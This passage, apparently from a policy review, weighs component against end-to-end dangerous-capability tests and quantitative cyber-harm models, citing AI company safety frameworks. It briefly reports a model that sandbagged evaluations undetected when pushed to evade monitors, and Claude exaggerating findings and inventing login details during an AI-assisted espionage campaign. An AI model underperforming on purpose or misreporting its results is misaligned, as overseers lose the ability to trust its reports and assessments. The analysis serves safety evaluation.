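None of the researchers discussed here fitted a compensatory or non-compensatory model to the results of dangerous-capability tests. That includes Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), whose version of the ADeLe study appeared in *Nature* a year after the first. They write in its supplement that the work is purely about capabilities, and they leave an extension to "safety" demands for the future. Among the evaluations described earlier, Google DeepMind's use of prepared milestones is the closest to Whitely's method, since it also multiplies success rates. But it estimates those rates for one agent at a time and doesn't measure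 ability and difficulty separately, so it can't predict how an agent with a different mix of skills would do.

The existing results offer little data for such an analysis. AISI's first range study covered seven models, and Burnell and colleagues considered even 29 a small sample.

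## From a limiting skill to a limit on real-world harm

Most of the methods described so far estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed, or how much AI improves its chances. Harm also depends on how many people try, how often they can try, and how much damage each success causes. The amount of harm may therefore depend little on a skill that limits success in a test, and heavily on a step that never fails in that test.

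In the cake example, packing was the limiting step. Suppose the sender has 52 hours free before a holiday. A home-baked cake takes 4 hours and 20 minutes, so the sender can post 12, and on average 3.6 arrive whole and on time. The sturdier box raises that to 5.4. Shop-bought sponge and icing cut the time per cake to 1 hour and 20 minutes, so the sender can post 39 cakes, of which 11.7 arrive whole and on time on average. Baking time therefore limits the number of cakes that arrive more than packing does, even though baking never fails. If the sender has only five relatives to feed, the better box is enough.

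### Attempts, success and damage

Risk analysts usually express this as a product:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Doubling any of the four factors doubles the expected harm. A test of skill provides evidence mainly about the chance of success, which also depends partly on the defenders. Attackers' money and staff affect how often they can try, and a victim's preparations affect how much harm a successful attack does.

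*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the four factors for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by the most capable states. The research organisation SaferAI led the project, which applies a general method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

One of the nine scenarios is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals copy a company's data, encrypt its files and demand payment. The researchers first estimated the harm without useful AI. They assumed 10 groups of about ten people, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success:

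10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Recovery costs make up $650,000 of the damage per attack. The other $165,000 is the average ransom, assuming 30% of victims pay $550,000 each. Even these inputs are uncertain, since published average ransoms across companies of all sizes differ by a factor of about five.

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the success rates of an attack's steps, which are taken from the 14 broad categories in MITRE ATT&CK. Gathering information and preparing tools often count as 100% successful, because no attack would begin without them. In the risk model, any difficulty with these steps appears as fewer attempts or as lower success at later steps. In Google's expert survey, the corresponding phases took more than half of an attack's resources. The most resource-intensive steps can therefore limit harm by reducing the number of attempts, even though they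 never appear as the weakest step.

### From benchmark scores to dollars

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers asked experts to estimate each factor's value if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

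The ransomware scenario had ten factors to estimate, counting separate steps and types of damage, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. These nine discussed their first answers in a workshop and then revised them.

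This took so much work that the researchers used human experts for only one scenario. For all nine scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates while playing five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked the estimates for implausible values.

A computer then drew a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times with different draws and experts. The table gives the most likely values for the ransomware scenario, based on Claude's estimates, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

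| | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |
| Total harm per year | $103m ($9m to $1.75bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

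The $102 million baseline multiplies single best guesses, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average, so their similarity doesn't mean that AI made no difference. The same difference in method makes the chance of success seem to fall from 6.4% to 1.6%.

With the AI of late 2025, the high estimate of total harm is about 200 times the low one. The most likely value roughly doubles between the two columns, a small change compared with that range. The simulation also can't show what happens as AI improves further, because the second column is already the top of the scale.

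The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. To find out how much each factor contributed, the researchers compared the logarithms of the factors' increases. For example, if the number of attackers doubled and the chance of success quadrupled, harm would rise eightfold, and they would attribute a third of the rise to attackers and two thirds to success. No factor was the largest contributor in every scenario, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

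In one scenario, small groups buy stolen passwords, copy an organisation's data and threaten to publish it. AI increased the number of attacks more in this scenario than in most others, but did not raise their estimated chance of success. An evaluator who measured only the success rate would have found no added danger.

Estimated harm fell in two scenarios, espionage by top state agencies and ransomware against large companies. Claude attributed this to current AI tools slowing down or misleading skilled attackers. But Claude also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline did, which lowers the average even if AI has no effect. These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders capable attackers.

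### Can experts estimate such numbers?

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no data link a benchmark score directly to success in real attacks, so the central step in their method depends on judgement. The two benchmarks are also poorly suited to estimating some factors. Several scenarios depend on the ability to deceive people, which neither benchmark tests. They used Cybench scores to estimate the size of ransoms because some Cybench tasks involve encryption, though they doubted that the scores and ransom sizes were closely related.

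For the ransomware scenario, they could compare Claude's estimates with those of the human experts. The estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by only 6% on average, but Claude's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times Claude's. If Claude was similarly conservative in the other eight scenarios, the figures for those are also too low.

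The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about these quantities than about chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attackers has no such limit. Still, experts seem to know least about the factors that capability tests don't measure. Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert estimated that one factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of difficulty.

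The risk model leaves out improvements that defenders might make in response, as well as AI companies' safeguards, and both omissions tend to make its estimates too high. It also doesn't separately estimate rare, catastrophic losses, which may make its estimates too low. Nobody can tell which effect is larger.

The researchers could make one rough check of the baseline. They scaled up the estimated ransoms to cover all ransomware groups and got about $600 million a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. This suggests that the baseline is of the right order of magnitude. But ransoms are only a fifth of the damage in the risk model, and the check does not test any of the estimates about AI.

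Murray and colleagues defend the exercise by arguing that explicit numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, and by noting that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their methods. They advise against basing decisions directly on the current figures, and consider comparisons between scenarios more useful than the dollar amounts. Those comparisons still need caution because they rely on Claude's estimates.

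### What disappears in a single score

Two risks can have the same expected harm but differ in how often attacks happen and how much damage each one does. The ransomware baseline is 128 successful attacks a year that cost $0.8 million each. A single $1 billion attack once a decade would have almost the same average yearly cost, but a government would prepare for it quite differently.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, show the same problem in AI model scores. They tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, and separately measured what a model knows, how well it resists pressure to help with something harmful, and how dangerous its answers are when it does respond. Adding these measures together would be meaningless, because one is an estimated ability from item response theory and others are percentages or points from a scoring guide.

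Models that score similarly on one measure can differ greatly on another. For example, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3 had almost the same average knowledge, but Claude Opus 4 scored 90 out of 100 for resisting pressure and DeepSeek V3 scored 60.

Even two measures that can sensibly be multiplied lose information when combined. Jin and colleagues calculated an "expected harm" score by multiplying the share of requests that a model answered by the average severity of its answers:

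| Model | Requests without a usable answer | Severity of answers (0–100) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 78.0 | 63.9 |

The first two models have nearly equal combined scores for different reasons. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered everything, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld some answers, but the answers it gave were more severe. To make each model safer, a developer would have to address a different problem first.

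Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-lowest combined score of the 12 models, although its answers were the most severe. It explicitly refused only 1% of requests. Another 17% produced an empty reply, probably because a filter outside the model had removed the answer. If those replies had been as severe as the rest, its combined score would have been 77.2, the highest of all. A low combined score could therefore come from a model that declines dangerous requests or from one that depends on a filter, and readers need the separate measures to tell which.

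The scores are rough. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated severity 18 points higher on average than three human experts did. Compared with other AI judges, it also favoured OpenAI's models over the others by 5 to 6 points, which is large enough to have produced the near tie between GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The near tie therefore illustrates how a single score loses information, but it is poor evidence that the two models are equally dangerous.

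The combined score also leaves out how many people might misuse a model and their access to materials. Jin and colleagues describe the score as points per request and say it does not measure real-world harm.

### An espionage campaign and a rise in attacks

Real attacks provide a partial check on these estimates. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and intervened at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, for example to approve moving from gathering information to breaking in, or to decide which data to take. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details, so people had to check its results.

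The share of work that AI did doesn't show how important the remaining human work was. If the campaign would have failed without a few human decisions, people were still a limit on it, however little time they spent. Anthropic did not run the same campaign without those decisions, so we can't tell from its account whether they were necessary.

The campaign is also relevant to the SaferAI estimate that the AI of late 2025 would reduce the harm from state espionage. A state-backed group evidently thought AI was worth using, but that doesn't prove AI made the group more successful. Claude also invented login details, which is the kind of friction the estimate assumed.

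A year later, evidence came from many attacks instead of one. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed a "marked" increase in such attacks across sectors as attackers delegated more work to machines. The agency's own post is titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rise had begun in September and that attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

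The attackers used agent software designed to test an organisation's defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Compared with people working without it, the software was faster and cheaper, searched more thoroughly and learned from its failures immediately. It was also "noisy", or easy for defenders to detect. The NCSC believed that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

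### Was volume the constraint that changed?

On its face, the NCSC's account suggests that AI relaxed a limit on volume. Attackers already had methods that worked against poorly protected organisations, and AI made it easier to use them more often. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar argument earlier in November. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne attributed the danger to the scale at which attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws, and said that AI had not created new kinds of attack.

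But if AI lets a beginner carry out an ordinary attack, the attack looks familiar to the victim even though a lack of skill had previously prevented it. Suppose that ten less skilled groups joined the ten in the ransomware baseline, made the same number of attempts and succeeded 3% of the time. The number of successful attacks would rise from 128 to 188, while the average success rate would fall from 6.4% to 4.7%. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that AI had increased the number of attempts and made attackers less skilled, when it had given the newcomers enough skill to take part.

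Persistence further blurs the distinction between the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. If each place an agent checks has a 1% chance of containing a usable weakness, an agent that checks 200 such places has an 87% chance of finding at least one, assuming the chances are independent. An analyst could record this persistence as more attempts, by counting each check, or as a higher chance of success per attempt, by counting the whole operation as one. Murray and colleagues also had trouble deciding what counts as an attempt, because a single phishing campaign can lead to attacks on many separate targets.

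Incident reports are also an imperfect measure of attack volume. Noisy attacks are easier to detect, so part of the recorded rise may come from defenders noticing a larger share of attacks. To separate volume from skill, analysts would need to know how many attackers there were, what each could do before using AI, and how often their attempts failed. Attackers rarely publish this information, and victims can report only the attacks they detect.

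The evidence for greater volume is still stronger than the evidence for new methods, at least for the autumn of 2026. In the SaferAI estimates, attempts per attacker never contributed most to the increase in harm. Claude's reasons included the risk of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure. The NCSC's description of cheap, tireless software suggests that attempts per attacker may have mattered more than Claude expected, although the recorded rise in volume could also reflect more attackers.

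Skill may matter more in future attacks. In December, the NCSC published another post, titled *A major step change in AI’s offensive cyber capability demands a response*. AISI's Zero Energy results showed that the newest models can get through a network that has no planted weaknesses. The methods the NCSC described in November may not be able to do this. The two posts are compatible if ordinary attackers mostly used cheap, older models while the best models improved.

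### Obstacles outside the AI system

More attempts don't always produce proportionally more harm. If attackers all depend on the same flaw and an organisation fixes it, further attempts can all fail, however many there are. The simple product doesn't account for this because it treats the chance of success as fixed while the number of attempts rises. Victims' choices also affect the total harm. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, if every company refused to pay, the direct damage per attack would fall by only a fifth, but criminals would lose their income and might stop attacking.

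CSIS adds a gate to its ladder image to mark the point at which a particular actor becomes able to cause a particular harm. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to achieve, and an actor may not reach it even with AI's help. For example, AI can produce propaganda in large quantities, but this doesn't give the actor an audience that trusts the source. In the nuclear case, CSIS considers the physical and institutional obstacles so large that AI would mainly help states that already have scientists and industrial facilities. A disaster that is hard to cause may still be worth preparing for.

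The product also works less well for attacks that have rarely or never happened. Murray and colleagues point out that the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are then zero. Any percentage increase on zero is still zero, so experts have to guess the absolute numbers. The method is therefore hard to transfer from common cybercrime to biological attacks, for which there is also little evidence about attackers' success rates or resources.

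Experts disagree about which kind of obstacle matters most in biology. CSIS emphasises physical access to materials and laboratories. It cites a 2026 project in which AI designed viruses that infect bacteria, but the work still required expert researchers, specialised models and extensive laboratory testing. Chan and colleagues also stress physical execution. Jia and colleagues, however, think people can learn many of the practical skills, and the reanalysis of Active Site's trial points to faulty planning.

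These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a skill may be learnable while materials remain hard to obtain, and an obstacle that stops an individual may not stop an organisation. Active Site gave every participant a laboratory and the necessary materials, so its trial can't show whether access or skill would matter more to someone who starts without either.

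## Should safety thresholds follow components or end-to-end success?

AI companies have to decide how to protect a model before anyone knows which obstacle limits real-world harm. They do this by writing capability thresholds in advance. A threshold can describe a component, such as finding unknown flaws in software, or an end-to-end result, such as a completed attack. The choice affects which tests a company runs, how early it gets a warning and which mistakes it is likely to make.

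### How a threshold triggers safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical creates a meaningful risk of severe harm by a route with no ready precedent, and it needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

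OpenAI first runs automated tests that stand in for the ability named in the threshold. It decides beforehand which scores would indicate that a model may have that ability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reviews the results and considers how sound the tests were, so no score is decisive by itself. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. Finally, the group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

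Safeguards vary with a model's stage of development and use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists isolated environments for research, close monitoring for use inside the company, and protections against large-scale misuse after release.

Anthropic used to have a similar arrangement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that its first policy, from 2023, matched capability levels with the protections each would require, and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps that division. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused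 while others continued with weak protections.

Under the recommendations, a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make "a strong argument" that the risk remains low. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer therefore has more freedom to use the best evidence available at the time, but outsiders have less to check its conclusion against.

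### What the current thresholds measure

| Threshold | What the model would have to do | What the wording tracks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Enable novices to create known threats | End-to-end result of a person with AI |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole technical process without a person | End-to-end result, with or without a person |
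| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, including by automating whole operations or by automating work on vulnerabilities | Either a component or an end-to-end result |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Develop ways to exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish | Either a component or an end-to-end result |
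| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use them | End-to-end result of a person with AI |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Substitute for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier | A component, defined by an end-to-end result |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | End-to-end ability, or its observed effect |

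All of these thresholds can be crossed before any harm occurs. The companies consider potential harm when they decide which abilities to worry about and how severe the consequences would have to be.

As of September 2026, a model could still meet OpenAI's cyber thresholds with either kind of result. The company had announced in August that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of its main security document. But when OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model, it again said that meeting either condition was enough.

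OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for that designation. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of writing exploits (working methods of using a flaw) for known vulnerabilities. Because it might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and wrote working exploits for them. This evidence mainly concerns one component, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI did not need to show that Astra could carry an attack through a whole network, although AISI later found that it could in a simulation.

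In a bottleneck assessment, evaluators treat the component ability as necessary, so they clear a model that lacks it. Under OpenAI's thresholds, the ability is instead sufficient to trigger safeguards, and a model that lacks it could still cross the threshold by automating whole attacks in some other way. OpenAI's rule is more cautious because either result triggers safeguards.

The High threshold for cyberattacks might still miss some dangers. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the threshold is vague, and that AI could massively help human attackers before it automates anything. The word "including" in the threshold leaves some room for such help, since it suggests that automation is only one way to remove a bottleneck. But both of the threshold's examples involve automation, so evaluators who rely on them would probably look for an agent working alone and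 pay less attention to a skilled attacker who gets twice as much done with AI.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons combines components and end-to-end success in another way. It names a component, scarce human expertise, but counts a model as replacing that expertise only if a well-resourced team could use it to complete a whole project that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Good answers to expert questions would therefore not be enough. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May so that it would "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording is precise about what matters, but evaluators can't safely run such a project, so most of their evidence will have to come from components and harmless imitations.

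The policy lists no threshold for cyberattacks. The one entry not in the table covers AI systems that companies or governments rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. That threshold depends on a system's access and position as well as its skills.

Google adds an early-warning level below the threshold. When Gemini 3 Pro reached that level for cyberattacks, Google could respond to rising component scores without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

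OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarizes the company's procedures for the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian law. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a much lower bar than in the Preparedness Framework. It sorts models into tiers by capability, and the upper two cyber tiers repeat the either/or conditions of High and Critical almost word for word. OpenAI calls the tiers measurable, but their descriptions contain no test scores, so someone still has to judge how well a model must do to reach each tier.

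The thresholds also differ in what they compare a model with. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons counts help beyond what the tools of 2021 provided. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI of 2023 as its baseline. CSIS recommends comparing a model with the tools an actor already has. With a fixed baseline, a model remains over the threshold even after equally good help becomes freely available elsewhere. If the baseline moves, a series of models could each add too little to count, even though together they had removed the obstacle.

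Most of the threshold wording therefore describes end-to-end success, but much of the evidence comes from testing components. OpenAI, for example, separately tests five stages of creating a biological threat. To judge from those results whether a model has reached the threshold, the company has to assume something about how the stages combine. OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, writing that some tests can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them doesn't necessarily mean a model has reached it.

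### The case for components

The argument for testing components has three premises:

1. To cause a certain harm by a certain route, an actor needs a particular skill.
2. The actor lacks that skill and can't get it elsewhere.
3. The model can't supply it.

If all three are true, the actor can't cause the harm by that route, however good the model is at everything else. A company could then clear a model by showing one missing skill, without simulating the rest of the chain.

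Component tests have practical advantages too. Many are automatic and quick, so a company can repeat them for every new version. They can also give a warning while end-to-end success is still too rare to observe. If an agent cuts its error rate per step from 20% to 10%, for example, a test of single steps would easily detect the progress, but the agent would still rarely complete a chain of 32 steps.

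OpenAI's record gives an example of such a warning. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In December, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High in cyber ability, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High. The component scores gave OpenAI about two months to prepare, though treating the model as High doesn't prove that it could complete a real attack.

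A component result can also show where safeguards belong. If a model mainly helps people find software flaws, a company can restrict that kind of work and still allow most programming. The company can't work out which requests to restrict from an end-to-end success rate alone.

The Frontier Model Forum lists several ways in which the argument's premises can fail. Experts may choose the wrong bottleneck. The Forum's example is a test of whether a model can come up with ideas for new biological threats. A model that does badly on it might still help in ways that nobody tested. In AISI's list of requirements for self-replication, obtaining machines seemed to involve passing identity checks, but other researchers' agents obtained them by taking over vulnerable machines.

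An actor may also get the missing skill from another model. Suppose a task needs two skills. One model succeeds at the first 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and another model has the opposite strengths. If the outcomes are independent, either model alone would complete the task 9% of the time, but someone who used each model for its stronger skill would complete it 81% of the time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that bottleneck assessments typically test models in isolation and so miss such combinations.

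A model that fails a test today may pass it a few months later because someone has built better software for it. OpenAI therefore treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or giving results an expiry date.

A model may fail a test on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. OpenAI saw this under instruction and did not report that the model does it without instruction. But sandbagging threatens any argument based on what a model can't do, including one based on failed end-to-end attempts.

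Evaluators who use component tests can address much of this by considering several routes to the same harm, testing models in combination, and repeating the tests when tools improve. They can also choose components that are hard to do without, such as a physical skill that every known route requires. These measures strengthen the case for component tests, but they don't cover routes that nobody has thought of, and most add tests and expert work, which reduces the cost advantage.

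### The case for end-to-end tests

The argument for testing the whole chain also has premises, but different ones:

1. The simulation contains everything that makes the real harm difficult.
2. The model, and any person using it, make a serious attempt with realistic resources.
3. They fail in enough attempts to rule out a worrying success rate.

If these are true, the harm can't be achieved, and no expert had to identify the deciding skill. A participant who works around a missing skill succeeds in the test, as they would in reality.

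Testing the whole chain also shows how well a model combines skills. The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's single-skill challenges gave little sign that only Astra would complete AISI's hardest range. Irregular also gave the models objectives on real, current products with no planted weakness. Astra's success rate on the easy challenges was 63%, and Sol's was 14%. These tasks are not whole attacks on a network, but the models had to find their own route, and the difference between them was much larger than on the single-skill challenges.

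Advocates of component tests can reply that few "end-to-end" tests cover the whole process. AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has already got into the network, and no human defenders respond. Participants in the largest laboratory trial received a laboratory and materials. If a model fails such a test, an evaluator who clears it must assume that the tested segment contains the real obstacle, and if it succeeds, an evaluator who calls it dangerous must assume that the missing parts would not have stopped it. Evaluators therefore still have to decide what is essential, but they do so when they design the simulation rather than when they choose a skill to test.

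Supporters of component thresholds can also point out that end-to-end success may come too late as a warning. AISI expected its hardest range to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. A company that started work on safeguards only after a model completed the chain would already have the dangerous model. Waiting for a laboratory trial would be slower still, since participants in the largest one worked for eight weeks and its results appeared the following year.

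Evaluators can solve the problem of late warning by scoring milestones within the simulation, so that they see progress before the first success. This makes the end-to-end test partly a component test, though the model still has to reach each component by itself. A trial with people, however, remains expensive no matter how carefully researchers score it, and rare successes make its result imprecise.

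Defenders of end-to-end tests can also point to evidence that AI has helped novices far more at the computer than in the laboratory. A company that relied on written tests alone could therefore exaggerate the danger. This supports using realistic trials to check component tests, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, because the results of the laboratory trial are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

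On balance, component tests are better than end-to-end tests for clearing a model that is plainly too weak and for noticing when a later model is getting close to the dangerous capability. Once a model has passed every component test that experts could think of, more component tests add little. The remaining uncertainty is about how the skills combine, which an end-to-end test addresses directly.

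### Acting before the question is settled

A company may have to decide whether to release a model while the tests are still inconclusive. Anthropic faced this in May 2025 when it launched Claude Opus 4. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force provided for a preliminary assessment, a comprehensive one, and then a decision about the model's capability, which determined the required safeguards. Anthropic activated the stronger ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

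The activation therefore shows that the tests could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 had the capability the threshold describes. It is not evidence that the model had it. Under Anthropic's current policy, the same protections are a minimum for models that might help novices in this area. They include filters that screen requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters.

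Anthropic had similar trouble with the threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that confident answers were becoming harder to reach and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for each model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, rather than relying on those assessments alone.

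OpenAI reports that, as a precaution, it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had reached it. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical ability in Astra. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all of its agents. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical, more than three weeks after the precaution had put these stronger controls in place.

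A company can also slow down independently of any threshold. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development even when its policy doesn't require a pause. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company held back the general release of new advanced models in November so that its safeguards could catch up.

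The choice between component and end-to-end thresholds matters less, but still matters, if a company takes precautions whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability. With component tests, the company cannot rule it out once the model has passed every test of a supposedly necessary skill. With end-to-end tests, this happens when the model has succeeded at least sometimes, or when there were too few attempts to exclude a worrying success rate. A model could pass every component test long before any model completes the whole chain.

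### False alarms and missed dangers

A false alarm occurs when a company adds safeguards to a model that didn't need them. A missed danger occurs when it leaves them out and the model did need them. Each kind of test can produce both errors:

| How the company decides | How a false alarm happens | How a danger gets missed |
|---|---|---|
| A model is safe if it lacks a necessary component | The model has every tested skill but can't combine them, or an untested obstacle remains | Actors can do without the component, or get it elsewhere |
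| A model is safe if it fails the whole chain | The simulation is easier than reality | The simulation is harder than reality, the budget is too small or there are too few attempts |

Which error matters more depends on what each costs. Suppose that a missed danger costs *M*, a false alarm costs *F*, and the safeguards would prevent the harm. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, adding safeguards is worthwhile on average when

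*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability of danger exceeds 1%, but if it is only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20%. Few tests could make anyone 99% sure that a model is safe, so a company that thinks a missed danger is far worse than a false alarm will often act before it knows whether the model is dangerous.

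Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may prefer to test too many models in depth, because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than running extra tests. But that comparison only considers the burden of testing, and safeguards can be much more burdensome.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one form of training for the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. These measures were also a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, so they cannot be attributed to the threshold alone. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including network defense and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

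OpenAI concluded that Astra was dangerous enough to need these protections, so they were not a response to a false alarm. Protections prompted by a false alarm would have been about as burdensome, without the benefit. In cybersecurity, they could even make people less safe, because defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. For this reason, CSIS wants defenders to have secure access to advanced models.

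The harm from a false alarm also depends on how narrow the safeguards are. Restricting one kind of request affects fewer people than a delay for everyone. Component tests can reduce this harm by showing which kind of help to restrict, but they are also likely to raise more false alarms, since a model can pass many tests of single skills before it can combine them. A company may accept the extra false alarms if they trigger only narrow protections. If crossing the threshold means halting development, as OpenAI's Critical level requires until suitable safeguards exist, a false alarm does far more harm, and better evidence about the whole chain is worth the effort.

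People also disagree about how harmful a missed danger would be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse of models in biology, chemistry and hacking is relatively low-stakes, at least when a company runs the model on its own computers, because small-scale misuse would probably happen first, and the company could notice it and withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for common cybercrime, where attacks are frequent and many are visible. It is less reassuring for a rare catastrophe that might come without smaller incidents first. It doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw those copies.

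OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm when an attacker can easily switch to another model. In the formula above, *M* would then be smaller for OpenAI, although the danger to the public would be just as great.

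### Published ways of combining the two

The Frontier Model Forum suggests using its three kinds of assessment in order of cost. A developer first compares the new model with older ones, which is usually enough for a model well below the frontier. If that isn't enough, the developer looks for a necessary skill that the model lacks. If the developer finds none, it runs a threat simulation to estimate the risk and check whether the proposed safeguards would be adequate.

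This order saves money, but errors at the start are hard to correct. If a comparison with older models wrongly clears a model, developers never run the simulation that would have revealed the danger. The Forum describes the sequence as a conceptual framework and expects developers to run some assessments in parallel or go back to earlier ones. It also suggests that they occasionally run human trials out of the usual order to check whether supposed bottlenecks are real. Simulation results can then help calibrate the cheaper tests by showing what component score goes with success in a more realistic setting.

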